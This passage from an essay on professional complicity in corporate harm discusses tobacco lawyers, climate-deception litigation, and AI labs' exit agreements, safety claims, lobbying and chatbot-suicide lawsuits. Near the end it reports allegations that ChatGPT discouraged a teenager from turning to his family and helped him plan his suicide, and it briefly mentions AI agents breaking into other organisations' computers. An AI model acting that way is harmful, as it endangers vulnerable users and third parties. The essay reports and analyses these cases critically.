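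Exxon's example is the most relevant warning for evaluators at labs that do publish. If an evaluator reports in a technical appendix that a model can break into computer networks, and her chief executive then tells a legislature that it cannot, publishing the finding does not fully meet her duty to the public. She should ask the company to correct the statement and, if it refuses, correct it herself as far as she safely and lawfully can. In 2019, Hoffert told Congress about Exxon's denial, more than twenty years after Raymond's speeches.

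## Are lawyers to blame for helping a harmful industry conceal evidence?

A lawyer who defends a cigarette company in court is doing a job the legal system needs, and many ethicists blame her little for it. Some tobacco lawyers also helped run the deception about smoking, which is not part of that job. Judges strongly condemned them for it, but apparently nobody punished them.

### What the tobacco lawyers did

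In her 2006 ruling against the cigarette companies, Judge Kessler wrote that lawyers had played an "absolutely central role" in the fraud, and called this "a sad and disquieting chapter" in the profession's history. Mooney reprints the passage in *Seven Days to Go*. Kessler found that lawyers told scientists what to study and what to avoid, and vetted research papers and publicity. They chose friendly scientific witnesses, paid them enormous fees and often hid their links to the industry. They devised policies for destroying documents, and made baseless claims of attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer secret.

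Lawyers had gained this power because the companies feared lawsuits. In 1964, British scientists who visited the American industry reported that a committee of company lawyers decided policy on research and public relations as well as on legal matters. Mark Gehan, who reviewed disputed documents for a Minnesota court, quotes their account in *Report of Special Master*. He also found a 1978 letter in which Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the scientific board of the Council for Tobacco Research, suggested renaming the council the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

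Richard Daynard, a law professor who had long promoted lawsuits against the tobacco industry, describes in *Lawyer Management of Systems of Evil* (1999) how lawyers closed company laboratories at least twice, seizing the notebooks and killing the animals. He also cites a 1990 report from the London office of the law firm Covington & Burling about its secret programme of scientific consultants. One consultant was an editor of *The Lancet* and another advised a committee of the House of Commons. The consultants had founded a learned society on indoor air quality, which, according to the report, could serve as an independent source of ideas. Daynard calls the payments to the consultants bribes. That may be too strong, since the report does not name them, but a society that hides its sponsor is deceptive whatever its members believe.

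In *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"* (2007), Guardino and Daynard searched an online archive of formerly secret company documents, along with court transcripts, rulings and published articles. They found lawyers trying to influence what company scientists believed and telling them not to publish damaging results. They concluded that smoking-related disease had spread partly because lawyers kept information from doctors and the public and wore many plaintiffs down until they dropped their cases. The documents are good evidence of what particular lawyers did, but they cannot show how common such conduct was or how many people would have quit smoking if lawyers had not interfered with the research.

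### How the crime–fraud exception works

The public knows about much of this only because judges made the companies hand over their lawyers' papers. Attorney–client privilege exists so that people will be frank with their lawyers, and it protects a client who confesses to a past crime but not one who wants help with a future crime. Aldisert (1992) set out this limit, called the crime–fraud exception, for a federal appeals court in *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc*. Judges apply the exception in stages.

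1. The judge asks whether the document is privileged at all. It must seek or give legal advice, or be part of the preparation for a lawsuit.
2. The other side can ask the judge to read the document in private. It needs facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the document may reveal a crime or fraud.
3. To break the secrecy, the other side needs evidence which, if believed, would show that the client was committing or planning a crime or fraud. It must also show that the lawyer's help furthered the wrong or was closely related to it.
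4. The client can reply with evidence and argument before the judge decides, and the document stays sealed until all appeals are over.

In *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc*, Susan Haines sued on behalf of the estate of Peter Rossi, who had smoked for 40 years. She wanted some 1,500 documents about the council's "special projects", the studies that lawyers had selected. Sarokin (1992) ruled that the exception applied and quoted notes from a 1981 meeting of company lawyers. One lawyer explained that a project became a council special project if the council's scientific director liked it, and a lawyers' project if he did not. The lawyer said of one study, "We did not want it out in the open."

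Seven months later the appeals court cancelled the ruling. When reviewing a magistrate judge's decision, Judge Sarokin had relied on evidence from an earlier tobacco trial that the magistrate judge never saw. He had also published extracts from the documents before the companies could appeal, and written that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". The appeals court gave the case to another judge to preserve the appearance of impartiality. It approved Sarokin's standard of proof but did not decide whether the lawyers had furthered a fraud.

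Gehan did decide that question, in a suit by the state of Minnesota and a health insurer. After three days of hearings in July 1997, he asked whether fraud was more likely than not, which is a harder test than Sarokin's. He found that lawyers had completely controlled the special projects and picked them for their chances of helping the industry. Readers of the published papers would probably have thought that the council's supposedly neutral scientific board had sponsored the research. Because the companies had a duty to investigate their product and warn customers, Gehan concluded that the lawyers' control of research fell within the exception.

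Gehan found no evidence that the researchers had falsified results or that anyone had stopped them publishing. He recommended that lawyers' discussions of pending lawsuits and their work on regulators' questions about additives stay secret. He did not extend that protection to letters in which Liggett's research bureau sent scientific information to the company's top lawyer. The other side could have seen the paperwork if research directors had chosen the studies, and Gehan saw no reason to hide it because lawyers had chosen them instead. About 39,000 documents eventually lost their protection in the Minnesota case, according to Daynard, and the companies appealed unsuccessfully as far as the US Supreme Court.

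Losing the privilege does not prove that a lawyer did wrong, because the exception depends on the client's intention. Sarokin noted that it can apply even if the lawyer is "altogether innocent". For instance, a company might tell an outside lawyer that a study is for a coming trial when it wants to hide the results. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, is harder to excuse because his own memo is evidence of what he intended. In the memo, written in 1979, he proposed that the company's British parent send its scientific papers through lawyers, whether or not they concerned litigation.

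### Did any of the lawyers face sanctions?

The Justice Department did not sue the lawyers or their firms in the racketeering case, and no bar authority appears to have disciplined any of them for what Kessler described. Congressman Meehan named one lawyer and his firm when he requested a criminal investigation in 1994, but prosecutors charged neither.

Nicholas Cannar, a former head of British American Tobacco's legal department, at least had to answer questions. According to the Justice Department, he and the company fought a subpoena through two Australian courts and lost, and the government took his testimony in a closed court in Sydney in June 2004. Having to testify is not a punishment and does not imply that he did anything wrong.

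This leniency does not show that the conduct was acceptable. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to help a client with conduct the lawyer knows is fraudulent. But a lawyer's clients are usually the people best placed to complain, and the cigarette companies had got what they wanted. Everyone else had to wait for the documents to come out, and by then much of the conduct was decades old.

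### Does being a lawyer excuse it?

Lawyers have a defence that chemists and sales managers lack, which is that everyone is owed counsel, including people who are guilty or hated. If every lawyer turned away clients she disapproved of, those clients would lose their cases before a judge heard them. On this view, which is the lawyers' version of role morality, a lawyer who accepts such a client is not answerable for what the client wants. The legal scholar Stephen Pepper argued in 1986 that a lawyer who screens clients by her own morals denies them rights that the law gives to everybody.

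The philosopher David Luban replied in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that a lawyer who justifies an act by her role is relying on the adversary system, in which each side argues its case before a neutral judge. She must therefore show that the system is good enough to justify that particular act. Luban thinks she can do this most easily in criminal defence, where one person faces the power of the state. It is harder when she defends a large company against a sick smoker, because she is then helping the stronger side. He also doubted that companies should enjoy attorney–client privilege on the same terms as people.

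Arthur Applbaum goes further in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). He imagines how Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, might have defended killing first for the king and then for the revolutionaries who had him behead the king. Much like a modern lawyer, Sanson argues that he was a professional, that he did not choose the victims, and that someone had to do it. Applbaum thinks a wrong act does not become permissible just because a role gives it another name. A lawyer who persuades a jury of something she believes to be false is trying to deceive them, even if her colleagues call it advocacy.

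Lawyers' defenders can answer that courts work better when lawyers argue for positions they doubt, since lawyers are often wrong about their own cases. That is a good reason to allow it, but because the reason depends on how courts work, it covers only what lawyers do in court or to prepare for it. The tobacco lawyers who directed research faced neither an opposing lawyer nor a judge. According to Kessler's findings, they helped plan the fraud, and Lepora and Goodin would probably treat some of them as co-principals in it.

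Daynard also criticizes lawyers who stayed within their role. Paul Bator, his former professor, argued in the 1980s that a federal law on cigarette labels barred many of the smokers' claims. Several appeals courts agreed, and the Supreme Court did not correct them until 1992. Daynard thinks this "professionally spotless" work did great harm. He even assigns some blame to lawyers who handled the companies' property deals, because they could have worked for someone else.

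Bator's contribution was large, but he has a strong defence under role morality. He made his argument in public, the plaintiffs' lawyers could answer it, and the judges who accepted it share responsibility for the result. The property lawyer contributed very little. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds is easier to criticise. He wrote that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all its money, a tactic that defeats the purpose of a trial even if it breaks no rule. The most admirable lawyer in Daynard's account is Marc Kasowitz, who advised the head of Liggett's parent company to stop misleading the public about smoking. His advice could matter because clients listen to their lawyers, which also makes it harder to excuse lawyers who gave the opposite advice.

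### Can a lawyer defend the past without prolonging the harm?

The crime–fraud exception suggests a rule that lawyers may defend a client's past conduct but may not help it do wrong in future. The rule is hard to apply to a company that is still selling the harmful product. In 1976 S. J. Green, a scientist at British American Tobacco, wrote that the companies denied in general that smoking caused disease because they hoped to avoid liability in particular cases. The denial was meant to win lawsuits over cigarettes already sold, but it also reassured people who were still buying cigarettes.

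It is more useful to ask whether the lawyer's work depends on keeping outsiders ignorant. Suppose a smoker sues, and the company's lawyer makes him prove that cigarettes caused his cancer. The smoker can call experts and ask for the company's research, so he has a fair chance to respond. If the lawyer also writes an advertisement saying that nobody knows what causes cancer, its readers have no such chance. Both acts help the company keep selling cigarettes, but the adversary system can justify only the first.

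### OpenAI's exit agreements and subpoenas

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Vox reported in May 2024 that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity had been most of his family's wealth. Within days, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it, though Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed such cancellations.

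Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer before he became its chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee about the condition. He said it was his fault that the problem had lasted so long. The agreements limited what people could say in the future rather than defending past conduct, and they worked only if the public did not hear from those people. By that test they are closer to the tobacco lawyers' secrecy than to Bator's argument in court.

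OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses differ from the tobacco case in an important way, because nobody has shown that OpenAI used them to hide a particular danger or that the lawyers who drafted them meant to. The tobacco lawyers in Judge Kessler's ruling knew of research that contradicted what their clients were saying. A lawyer who copied a harsh clause from another company's contract may only have been careless. Such clauses are common, and Anthropic also dropped some from its severance agreements in 2024. Still, a lawyer at an AI lab could have foreseen that the clause would silence people who left over safety concerns.

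OpenAI's lawyers drew criticism again in 2025, when they subpoenaed several nonprofit groups during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at a small AI policy group called Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Finding out whether an opponent is paying one's critics is a normal part of defending a lawsuit, but the demand for messages about a bill is harder to connect with that purpose. A subpoena can burden a small group much as R.J. Reynolds' tactics burdened smokers' lawyers, but there is no evidence that OpenAI's lawyers sent these to burden the groups.

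### Can a lab keep its safety tests secret?

In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied the crime–fraud exception to Meta. She found that its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling shows that judges still apply the reasoning of the tobacco cases, but the research concerned social media, so it is not evidence about lawyers who advise on AI models.

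Suppose an AI lab finds that its new model can help a beginner make a virus. If the lab asks its lawyer whether it must tell a regulator, their exchange should stay secret, because the lab will get better advice if it can be frank. If she tells the evaluators to send every future result to her so that no court will see it, she is doing what Wells proposed. Some lawyers would say that labs will test less if a plaintiff can later read the results. That is a serious worry, but it justifies protecting the advice rather than the results. In American law, attorney-client privilege already covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts.

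The exception also has a gap that matters more for AI than for tobacco. It requires a crime or a fraud, and selling a dangerous product is not necessarily either. The cigarette companies committed fraud by denying what they knew. A lab that publicly admits its models could be catastrophic but keeps the details with its lawyers may not be committing fraud. A lawyer troubled by this has limited freedom to speak. The American Bar Association's model rules let her reveal secrets to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury, which would have covered cigarettes but probably not a disaster she thinks has a 5 percent chance. California's narrower rule applies only to criminal acts.

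### What whistleblower law changes

Other employees have had more protection since January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can act on it, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell the person who made a report what they are doing about it.

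Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that someone has broken the law. California's act also protects employees who report a harm they expect, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The danger must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An evaluator whose managers ignore her finding that a model can help make a virus could probably use the act, but it would not help an engineer who simply thinks the whole industry is reckless.

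The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who maintains the computing cluster would have to rely on other laws. It also does not protect someone who goes straight to the press, as Wigand went to CBS. For the evaluators it covers, fear of being fired is now a weaker excuse for staying silent than it was for DeNoble. Such laws protect lawyers less. California's general whistleblower statute has an exception for attorney–client secrets, so a company lawyer who learns that her client is burying test results may have to object in private and resign if that fails.

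## How are marketers, consultants and lobbyists judged for misleading the public?

Marketers, consultants and lobbyists contribute to harm by influencing what other people believe. American courts have held companies liable for lies in their advertising but have rarely punished the people who wrote the advertisements. The courts also protect most lobbying, even when it is misleading. Moral judgment can be harsher, since someone who knowingly hides a danger may be more to blame than someone who makes the dangerous product.

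### Hill and Knowlton and the Frank Statement

In December 1953 the cigarette companies hired Hill and Knowlton, a public relations firm run by John Hill. Scientists had just reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice caused tumours, and the companies wanted to calm their customers. Hill's firm advised them to set up a committee with "research" in its name, because this would make the committee's statements more credible. On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the committee in the "Frank Statement", which ran in more than 400 newspapers. In it they also promised to put people's health above "every other consideration" in their business.

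The government later listed this advertisement as the first of the 148 racketeering acts it alleged. The companies replied that their promises had not been false when they made them. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the companies began a joint campaign of denial in the 1950s, although they recognised in internal documents that smoking was linked to disease. But she also found that scientists had not reached a consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964, so an honest person could have said in January 1954 that the question was open. The promise to put health first is harder to defend, because the companies were already planning how to protect their sales.

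Hill's firm knew more than it told newspaper readers. While preparing the campaign, its staff interviewed the companies' research directors, one of whom said it would be wonderful if his company were the first to make a "cancer-free cigarette". The remark gave Hill a reason to ask whether cigarettes caused cancer, though it does not prove he thought they did. He also helped design the plan, which Lepora and Goodin count towards a person's contribution, so he is much harder to excuse than the newspapers that printed the advertisement. In 1964, when his firm could no longer plead that scientists were undecided, it was still working for the industry.

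In the racketeering case, the government sued the cigarette companies but not Hill and Knowlton. It argued that when the firm mailed a press release for the companies, the companies had "caused" the mailing. That was enough to hold the companies responsible for their agents' words, so nobody had to decide what the agents themselves believed. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, can hold an advertising agency itself liable if the agency helped create a deceptive advertisement and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive.

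### "Light" cigarettes and young smokers

Cigarette companies misled smokers about "light" cigarettes with tar numbers on the packet that were, in a sense, accurate. Laboratories measured tar with a machine that took one small puff a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air, so the machine recorded less tar. But smokers who wanted their usual dose of nicotine took bigger puffs, smoked more cigarettes or covered the holes with their fingers and lips. The companies knew this, and Kessler found that when marketing to people who might otherwise have quit, they still presented these cigarettes as less harmful.

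Her order covered implied claims as well as explicit ones. According to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*, she banned "light", "low tar", "ultralight", "mild" and "natural". Smokers took these words as reassurance, as the companies expected, even though none of them is a checkable claim about cancer.

How much blame a marketer deserves for this depends on what she knew. A brand manager who had read the research on how people smoked, and still approved a campaign built on the tar figures, knew that the campaign would mislead. A copywriter at an outside agency might have known only the official figures. Perhaps he should have wondered why a cigarette company was so keen to sell a weaker drug, but failing to do so is a much smaller fault than knowingly misleading people. The same is true of spokespeople. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's main lobbying body,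 ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" to teach the industry's arguments, and some of its graduates probably believed them.

Kessler also found that the companies marketed cigarettes to people under 21 while publicly denying it. In its case, the government cited a December 1959 letter in which an advertising agency sent R.J. Reynolds a study of the smoking habits of high school and college students. In July 1963 the Tobacco Institute told newspapers that the industry did not intend to encourage young people to smoke. A Philip Morris researcher wrote in 1981 that "today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer".

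Reynolds's lie about recruiting fifteen-year-olds was arguably a lesser wrong than the recruiting itself. If the company had announced what it was doing, its advertisements would have been honest but still indefensible, because a fifteen-year-old is badly placed to judge the risk of harm at sixty. Marketers who target children are therefore to blame for whom they persuade, even if everything they say is true.

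### What Multnomah County alleges

*County of Multnomah v. Exxon Mobil* could show how a court treats such people in the fossil fuel industry. The county, which includes Portland, Oregon, sued in June 2023 over the heatwave of June 2021, which killed 69 of its residents. It wants more than $51 billion, nearly all of it for a fund to prepare for future heat, fire and drought. Most of the defendants produce or sell fuel, but four do neither. The following claims about those four are the county's, and no court has yet found any of them to be true.

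Multnomah County's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's largest American trade association, told its members about global warming but not the public. It quotes the institute's president, Frank Ikard, who warned members in 1965 that "time is running out" to save the world from the consequences of pollution. Ikard was summarising a report by the US president's scientific advisers, so the speech shows that the institute had heard the warning, not that it agreed. The county also relies on the "Victory" memo of 1998, a plan for a publicity campaign. Its drafters, who included the institute's staff, defined victory partly as getting ordinary people to recognise uncertainties in climate science. The memo is stronger evidence of intent, but it was only a proposal, and the county still has to show what the drafters did with it.

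The Western States Petroleum Association represents oil companies in five states. Multnomah County's *Second Amended Complaint* accuses it of playing down the harm from its members' products in Oregon. The county says this kept demand up and left it unprepared for the heat.

In October 2024 the county added as a defendant the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation. The institute's founder, Art Robinson, a biochemist who later became a Republican state senator, circulated a petition stating that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that humans were dangerously affecting the climate, according to KGW, a Portland television station. The institute says more than 31,000 scientists and engineers have signed it. The county alleges that the institute also sent out an article made to look like a peer-reviewed study, and that the petition received money from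 the Heartland Institute, a think tank funded by Exxon and Koch among others.

McKinsey, the consulting firm, is the most unusual defendant. Drilled, a climate news outlet, calls it the first "enabler" to be sued in a climate case. Enablers are firms outside the fuel industry that help it win public acceptance, money or favourable policy. The county accuses McKinsey of taking part in the misinformation campaign. It says McKinsey has worked since 2010 for at least 43 of the hundred companies the county ranks as the biggest carbon polluters, and earned at least $50 million from Chevron in 2019. But the passage setting out the case against McKinsey is mostly about clients and fees, and it includes no misleading statement that the firm wrote or recommended. If McKinsey only helped Chevron drill more cheaply, it did not deceive anyone, though it may have contributed to climate change.

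But consultants can be liable for their advice. In DeSmog (2023), Benjamin Franta, an Oxford researcher who later became an expert witness for the county, compared the case with McKinsey's work on opioids. McKinsey had advised Purdue Pharma on how to sell more of the painkiller OxyContin. In December 2024 the firm agreed to pay $650 million to settle a federal investigation. A former senior partner, Martin Elling, pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying records, and he went to prison for that rather than for the advice. It is also easier to connect a plan for selling one drug with particular overdoses than to connect general business advice with a heatwave.

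### What the judge decided

On 2 November 2026 Judge Adele Ridenour let nearly all of the case go ahead. The defendants had argued that federal law on air pollution prevents a county from suing over worldwide emissions. She replied that emissions are part of how the harm came about, but that the conduct "which forms the gravamen of the County's claims" is the defendants' alleged misrepresentation and failure to warn (quoted in the county's announcement, Multnomah County 2026).

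This reasoning matters for the four non-producers because none of them burns or sells oil. If the wrong is deceiving the public, a trade association may have committed it directly, whereas it would be at most a distant helper in emitting carbon dioxide.

Valero, a refiner, was the only company released from the case. Ridenour found too little to connect it with Oregon or with the alleged campaign, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *County of Multnomah v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. Her ruling concerned her court's power over Valero, and the county may try again. OPB's *Multnomah County's billion-dollar climate accountability lawsuit a step closer to trial* (2026) reported that Chevron's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, said other courts had thrown out similar claims. The Supreme Court's decision in the Boulder case could still end this one.

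A judge who refuses to dismiss a case decides that the claims could succeed if the facts are as the plaintiff says. Kessler heard nine months of evidence before she found that anyone had lied, whereas Ridenour has not held a trial. It would be unfair to call the trade associations deceivers because of Ridenour's ruling, just as it would have been unfair to call the cigarette companies racketeers in 1999, before Kessler had heard the evidence.

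The county's side has not been entirely open either. Chevron complained in 2025 that the county's lead lawyer had supported or influenced two climate studies in *Nature* without telling the court, although the county cited them as independent work. The judge did not find a fraud on the court, but she said that the county's reliance on the studies would carry "absolutely no weight" and that this was no way to practise law. The county's allegations against the Oregon Institute also include hidden sponsorship, which is a fault whether or not the research is sound.

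### Why the law protects lobbying

The defendants also argue that the county is punishing them for free speech, an argument Ridenour did not decide in November. Oregon, like many states, has an "anti-SLAPP" law, which lets a defendant ask a judge to throw out a lawsuit aimed at speech on public issues. (SLAPP stands for strategic lawsuit against public participation.) Davis Wright Tremaine's *Courts Continue to Define the Strength of Oregon's Robust Anti-SLAPP Statute* (2015) explains that the law covers statements to government, public statements on matters of public interest, and other conduct that furthers the rights of speech and petition. If the law applies, the county must produce evidence that it will probably win.

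The county's lawyers, Worthington & Caron, answer in their *Summary of Plaintiff Multnomah County's Opposition to Defendants' Joint Anti-SLAPP Motion* (2025) that the law does not protect commercial fraud and that the suit is exempt from parts of the law because a public attorney has joined it. Both sides were still arguing over the motions in early November 2026, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Oregon county's Big Oil lawsuit moves toward discovery and trial*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that such a motion normally stops the plaintiff from demanding documents until the judge rules. Those documents would probably be the best evidence of whether the speakers knew they were wrong. ExxonMobil (2021) tried a similar defence in Massachusetts, where the highest court held that the state's anti-SLAPP law did not apply to suits by the attorney general.

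These motions rely on an older rule, petitioning immunity, which largely shields people from liability for lobbying the government. The rule began with a case about a public relations firm. In 1949, railroads in the eastern United States hired the firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to turn the public against truck companies. The firm arranged for attacks on truckers to appear to come from independent citizens' groups, and Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued the railroads and the firm. In 1961 the Supreme Court held unanimously that antitrust law does not apply to attempts to influence the government, even selfish ones. It called the deception "reprehensible" but said it did not make the campaign an antitrust violation.

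Other courts later applied the immunity to many other kinds of claim. But it does not cover a sham, such as a stream of baseless objections filed only to delay a competitor. In the tobacco case, the D.C. Circuit also said that the immunity does not protect petitions based on fraud or deliberate misrepresentation. Courts disagree about how far that exception applies to lies told to a legislature.

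The First Amendment protects many lies about politics, but not false or misleading advertisements for a product. The two can be hard to separate because a company can talk about its product and about politics in the same sentence. In 2002, California's supreme court ruled by four votes to three that Nike's statements defending the treatment of workers in its factories were commercial speech. The parties settled before a court decided whether the statements were true. An oil company's newspaper advertisement against a climate treaty is just as hard to classify.

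The four non-producers in the Oregon case would have different defences. The Oregon Institute perhaps has the best claim that it was petitioning, since its main contribution was a petition against a climate treaty. The trade associations did some lobbying and some publicity, and a judge may have to go through their statements one by one. McKinsey advised its clients privately, so its work is harder to describe as lobbying or publicity. The county's lawyers go too far when they list lobbying campaigns among the defendants' mainly commercial conduct. Most business lobbying is about money, so treating it as commercial for that reason would leave very little of petitioning immunity.

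### Is a deceiver worse than a producer?

Suppose a landlord's boiler leaks carbon monoxide. The plumber who fitted it did poor work and knows it. The letting agent, who has seen the plumber's report, tells the tenants their alarm is faulty and they should take out the battery. The agent did not cause the leak, but he is at least as much to blame as the plumber, because the tenants would otherwise have opened the windows and left.

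The moral case against deceivers works in the same way. People have some chance to protect themselves from a dangerous product, because they can stop buying it, take precautions or ask the government to regulate it. A successful lie about the danger removes all of these chances. Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), compares deceit with violence because both can make people act against their will. The county similarly argues that if the companies had told the truth, people in Oregon would have bought less fuel and the county would have been readier for the heat. One lie can also serve a whole industry. Hill's campaign helped to sell every company's cigarettes, whereas an engineer at Philip Morris contributed only to the cigarettes that company made.

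There are two good objections to blaming deceivers more than producers. The first is that a lie does harm only if people believe it and would have acted differently without it. Many smokers kept smoking after 1964 although they had heard the warnings. A public relations officer whose press release nobody believed has contributed little to the harm, however bad her intentions. The second is that knowing the truth does not always help people avoid harm. A smoker who learns the facts can quit, at least in principle, but villagers under bombardment gain very little from accurate information about the shells. Climate change is in between, since an informed driver cannot protect herself from other people's emissions and needs her government to act.

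For a product like cigarettes, those who mislead the public are probably more to blame than those who make the product, because information is most of the protection people have. For weapons, the maker and the user bear more of the blame. When only government can protect people, the most harmful deception is often aimed at voters and legislators, and the law protects speakers most when they address those audiences.

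Lobbyists can give good reasons for petitioning immunity. A democracy needs people to argue for their own interests, and companies often know things about their industry that legislators do not. A lobbyist who tells a committee that a carbon tax will close a refinery may be selfish, and may be wrong, but the committee can question her and call her opponents to testify. If she could be sued for being wrong, so could an environmental group that overestimated the danger of a pesticide. Judges would also have to decide which side of a political argument was true, often with politicians watching closely.

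But they are reasons to keep courts out, not to think the lobbyist did nothing wrong. They also assume that she is arguing in the open. Her opponents can only answer her properly if they know whom she works for, and the committee can only rely on her expertise if she honestly reports what she knows. The railroads hid their role behind fake citizens' groups. A lobbyist misreports what she knows if she tells the committee that her company has found no danger after reading its study that found one. Petitioning immunity may protect both from a lawsuit, but the lobbyist has done much the same as the letting agent.

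Sincerely believing a misleading message greatly reduces a person's blame for spreading it, but doesn't remove it entirely. Robinson seems to have sincerely held his views about the climate for decades. If so, he is more like Clarence Little than like the tobacco executives who had been told otherwise, and his main faults would be refusing to reconsider and, if the county is right, presenting an article as something it was not. An oil executive who paid for Robinson's petition after reading their own company's projections would have less excuse for spreading the same message.

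### A contested safety claim by an AI company

AI companies make safety claims to customers as well as legislators. On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT and could therefore safely relax its restrictions in most cases. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, replied in the *New York Times* that the company should prove this.

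The day before Adler's article appeared, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman had recently announced 800 million weekly users, so these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also reported that its updated model responded as the company wanted in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. Adler complained that OpenAI had not shown how the numbers of distressed users had changed over the previous months.

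The figures do not show that Altman contradicted what his company knew. They measure how many users are in distress, and many of those people would be in distress even if they didn't use ChatGPT. The test results support the claim that the model's replies had improved. But "mitigate" can mean either that a problem is smaller or that it is under control, and a worried parent would probably have understood it in the second sense. A failure rate of about one in eleven on the hardest conversations does not support that reading.

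The word worked a little like "mild" on a cigarette packet, though the comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because the cigarette companies hid their research on how people smoked, while OpenAI published its figures within two weeks. On this evidence Altman was careless rather than deceitful, but that judgment would change if internal documents showed that he had been told the problem was not under control. Because the claim was about his own product, a court would probably treat it as commercial speech, and he could not easily defend it as political speech.

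### Political spending by AI companies and their leaders

In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. The group argues for a single national policy on AI instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

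An affiliated committee called Think Big ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the US immigration authorities. The advertisements contained little about AI. Bores says he left Palantir because of its work for those authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's donors, had co-founded Palantir.

The advertisements made no claim about the danger of AI, so it is hard to find a contradiction between what the speakers said and what OpenAI knew. The closest thing to one is in Brockman's record. In May 2023 he, Altman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need an international agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects. Someone who believes that can still oppose state laws, since he may want one strong national or international rule instead of fifty weak ones. But if Brockman does not push as hard for the strong rule as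 his group does against the weak ones, his critics can fairly say that his spending is inconsistent with his warnings, though not that he is deceiving the public.

The advertisements were also misleading because a voter who saw them could not have guessed that the people paying cared mainly about AI policy. The donors' names are at least on public record, unlike those of the railroads' invented citizens. Anthropic has also spent money on politics, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic announced the gift itself, and the group's position matches the company's public position. Opponents suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors, and they can argue this to voters because they know who paid.

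Many of the claims AI lobbyists dispute are forecasts, so they have more room for honest disagreement than the tobacco industry had after 1964. A lobbyist for an AI lab can sincerely tell a senator that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. But she cannot honestly say that the lab's model is unable to help someone make a virus if its evaluators have reported that it can. Their result is a fact about the model that the senator has no other way of learning.

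California law now holds the company responsible for some statements of this kind. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act would not cover Altman's remark about mental health, which did not concern a catastrophic risk. A lab that lied to legislators might also argue that petitioning immunity protects it, and no court seems to have decided whether it does.

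## Which AI harms are documented, and whom do the lawsuits blame?

Families have linked suicides to chatbots, and AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers. In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces using an AI-enabled targeting system struck a school. The extent of AI's contribution is clear only for the break-ins. Most plaintiffs blame companies, and when they also name a person, it is nearly always a founder or chief executive.

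### Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents say that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. By their count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. They also say that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

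OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. The chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether he would have lived without it, because a teenager in despair may both seek out a chatbot and get worse by talking to it. Epidemiologists solved a similar problem with smoking by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of chatbots and suicide, so these deaths are documented one at a time and there is no reliable total.

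Blame also depends on whether anyone at OpenAI read the 377 flags. If no employee did, then by the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the tobacco case nobody there knew about Adam, and the person to blame is whoever decided that such flags needed no human response.

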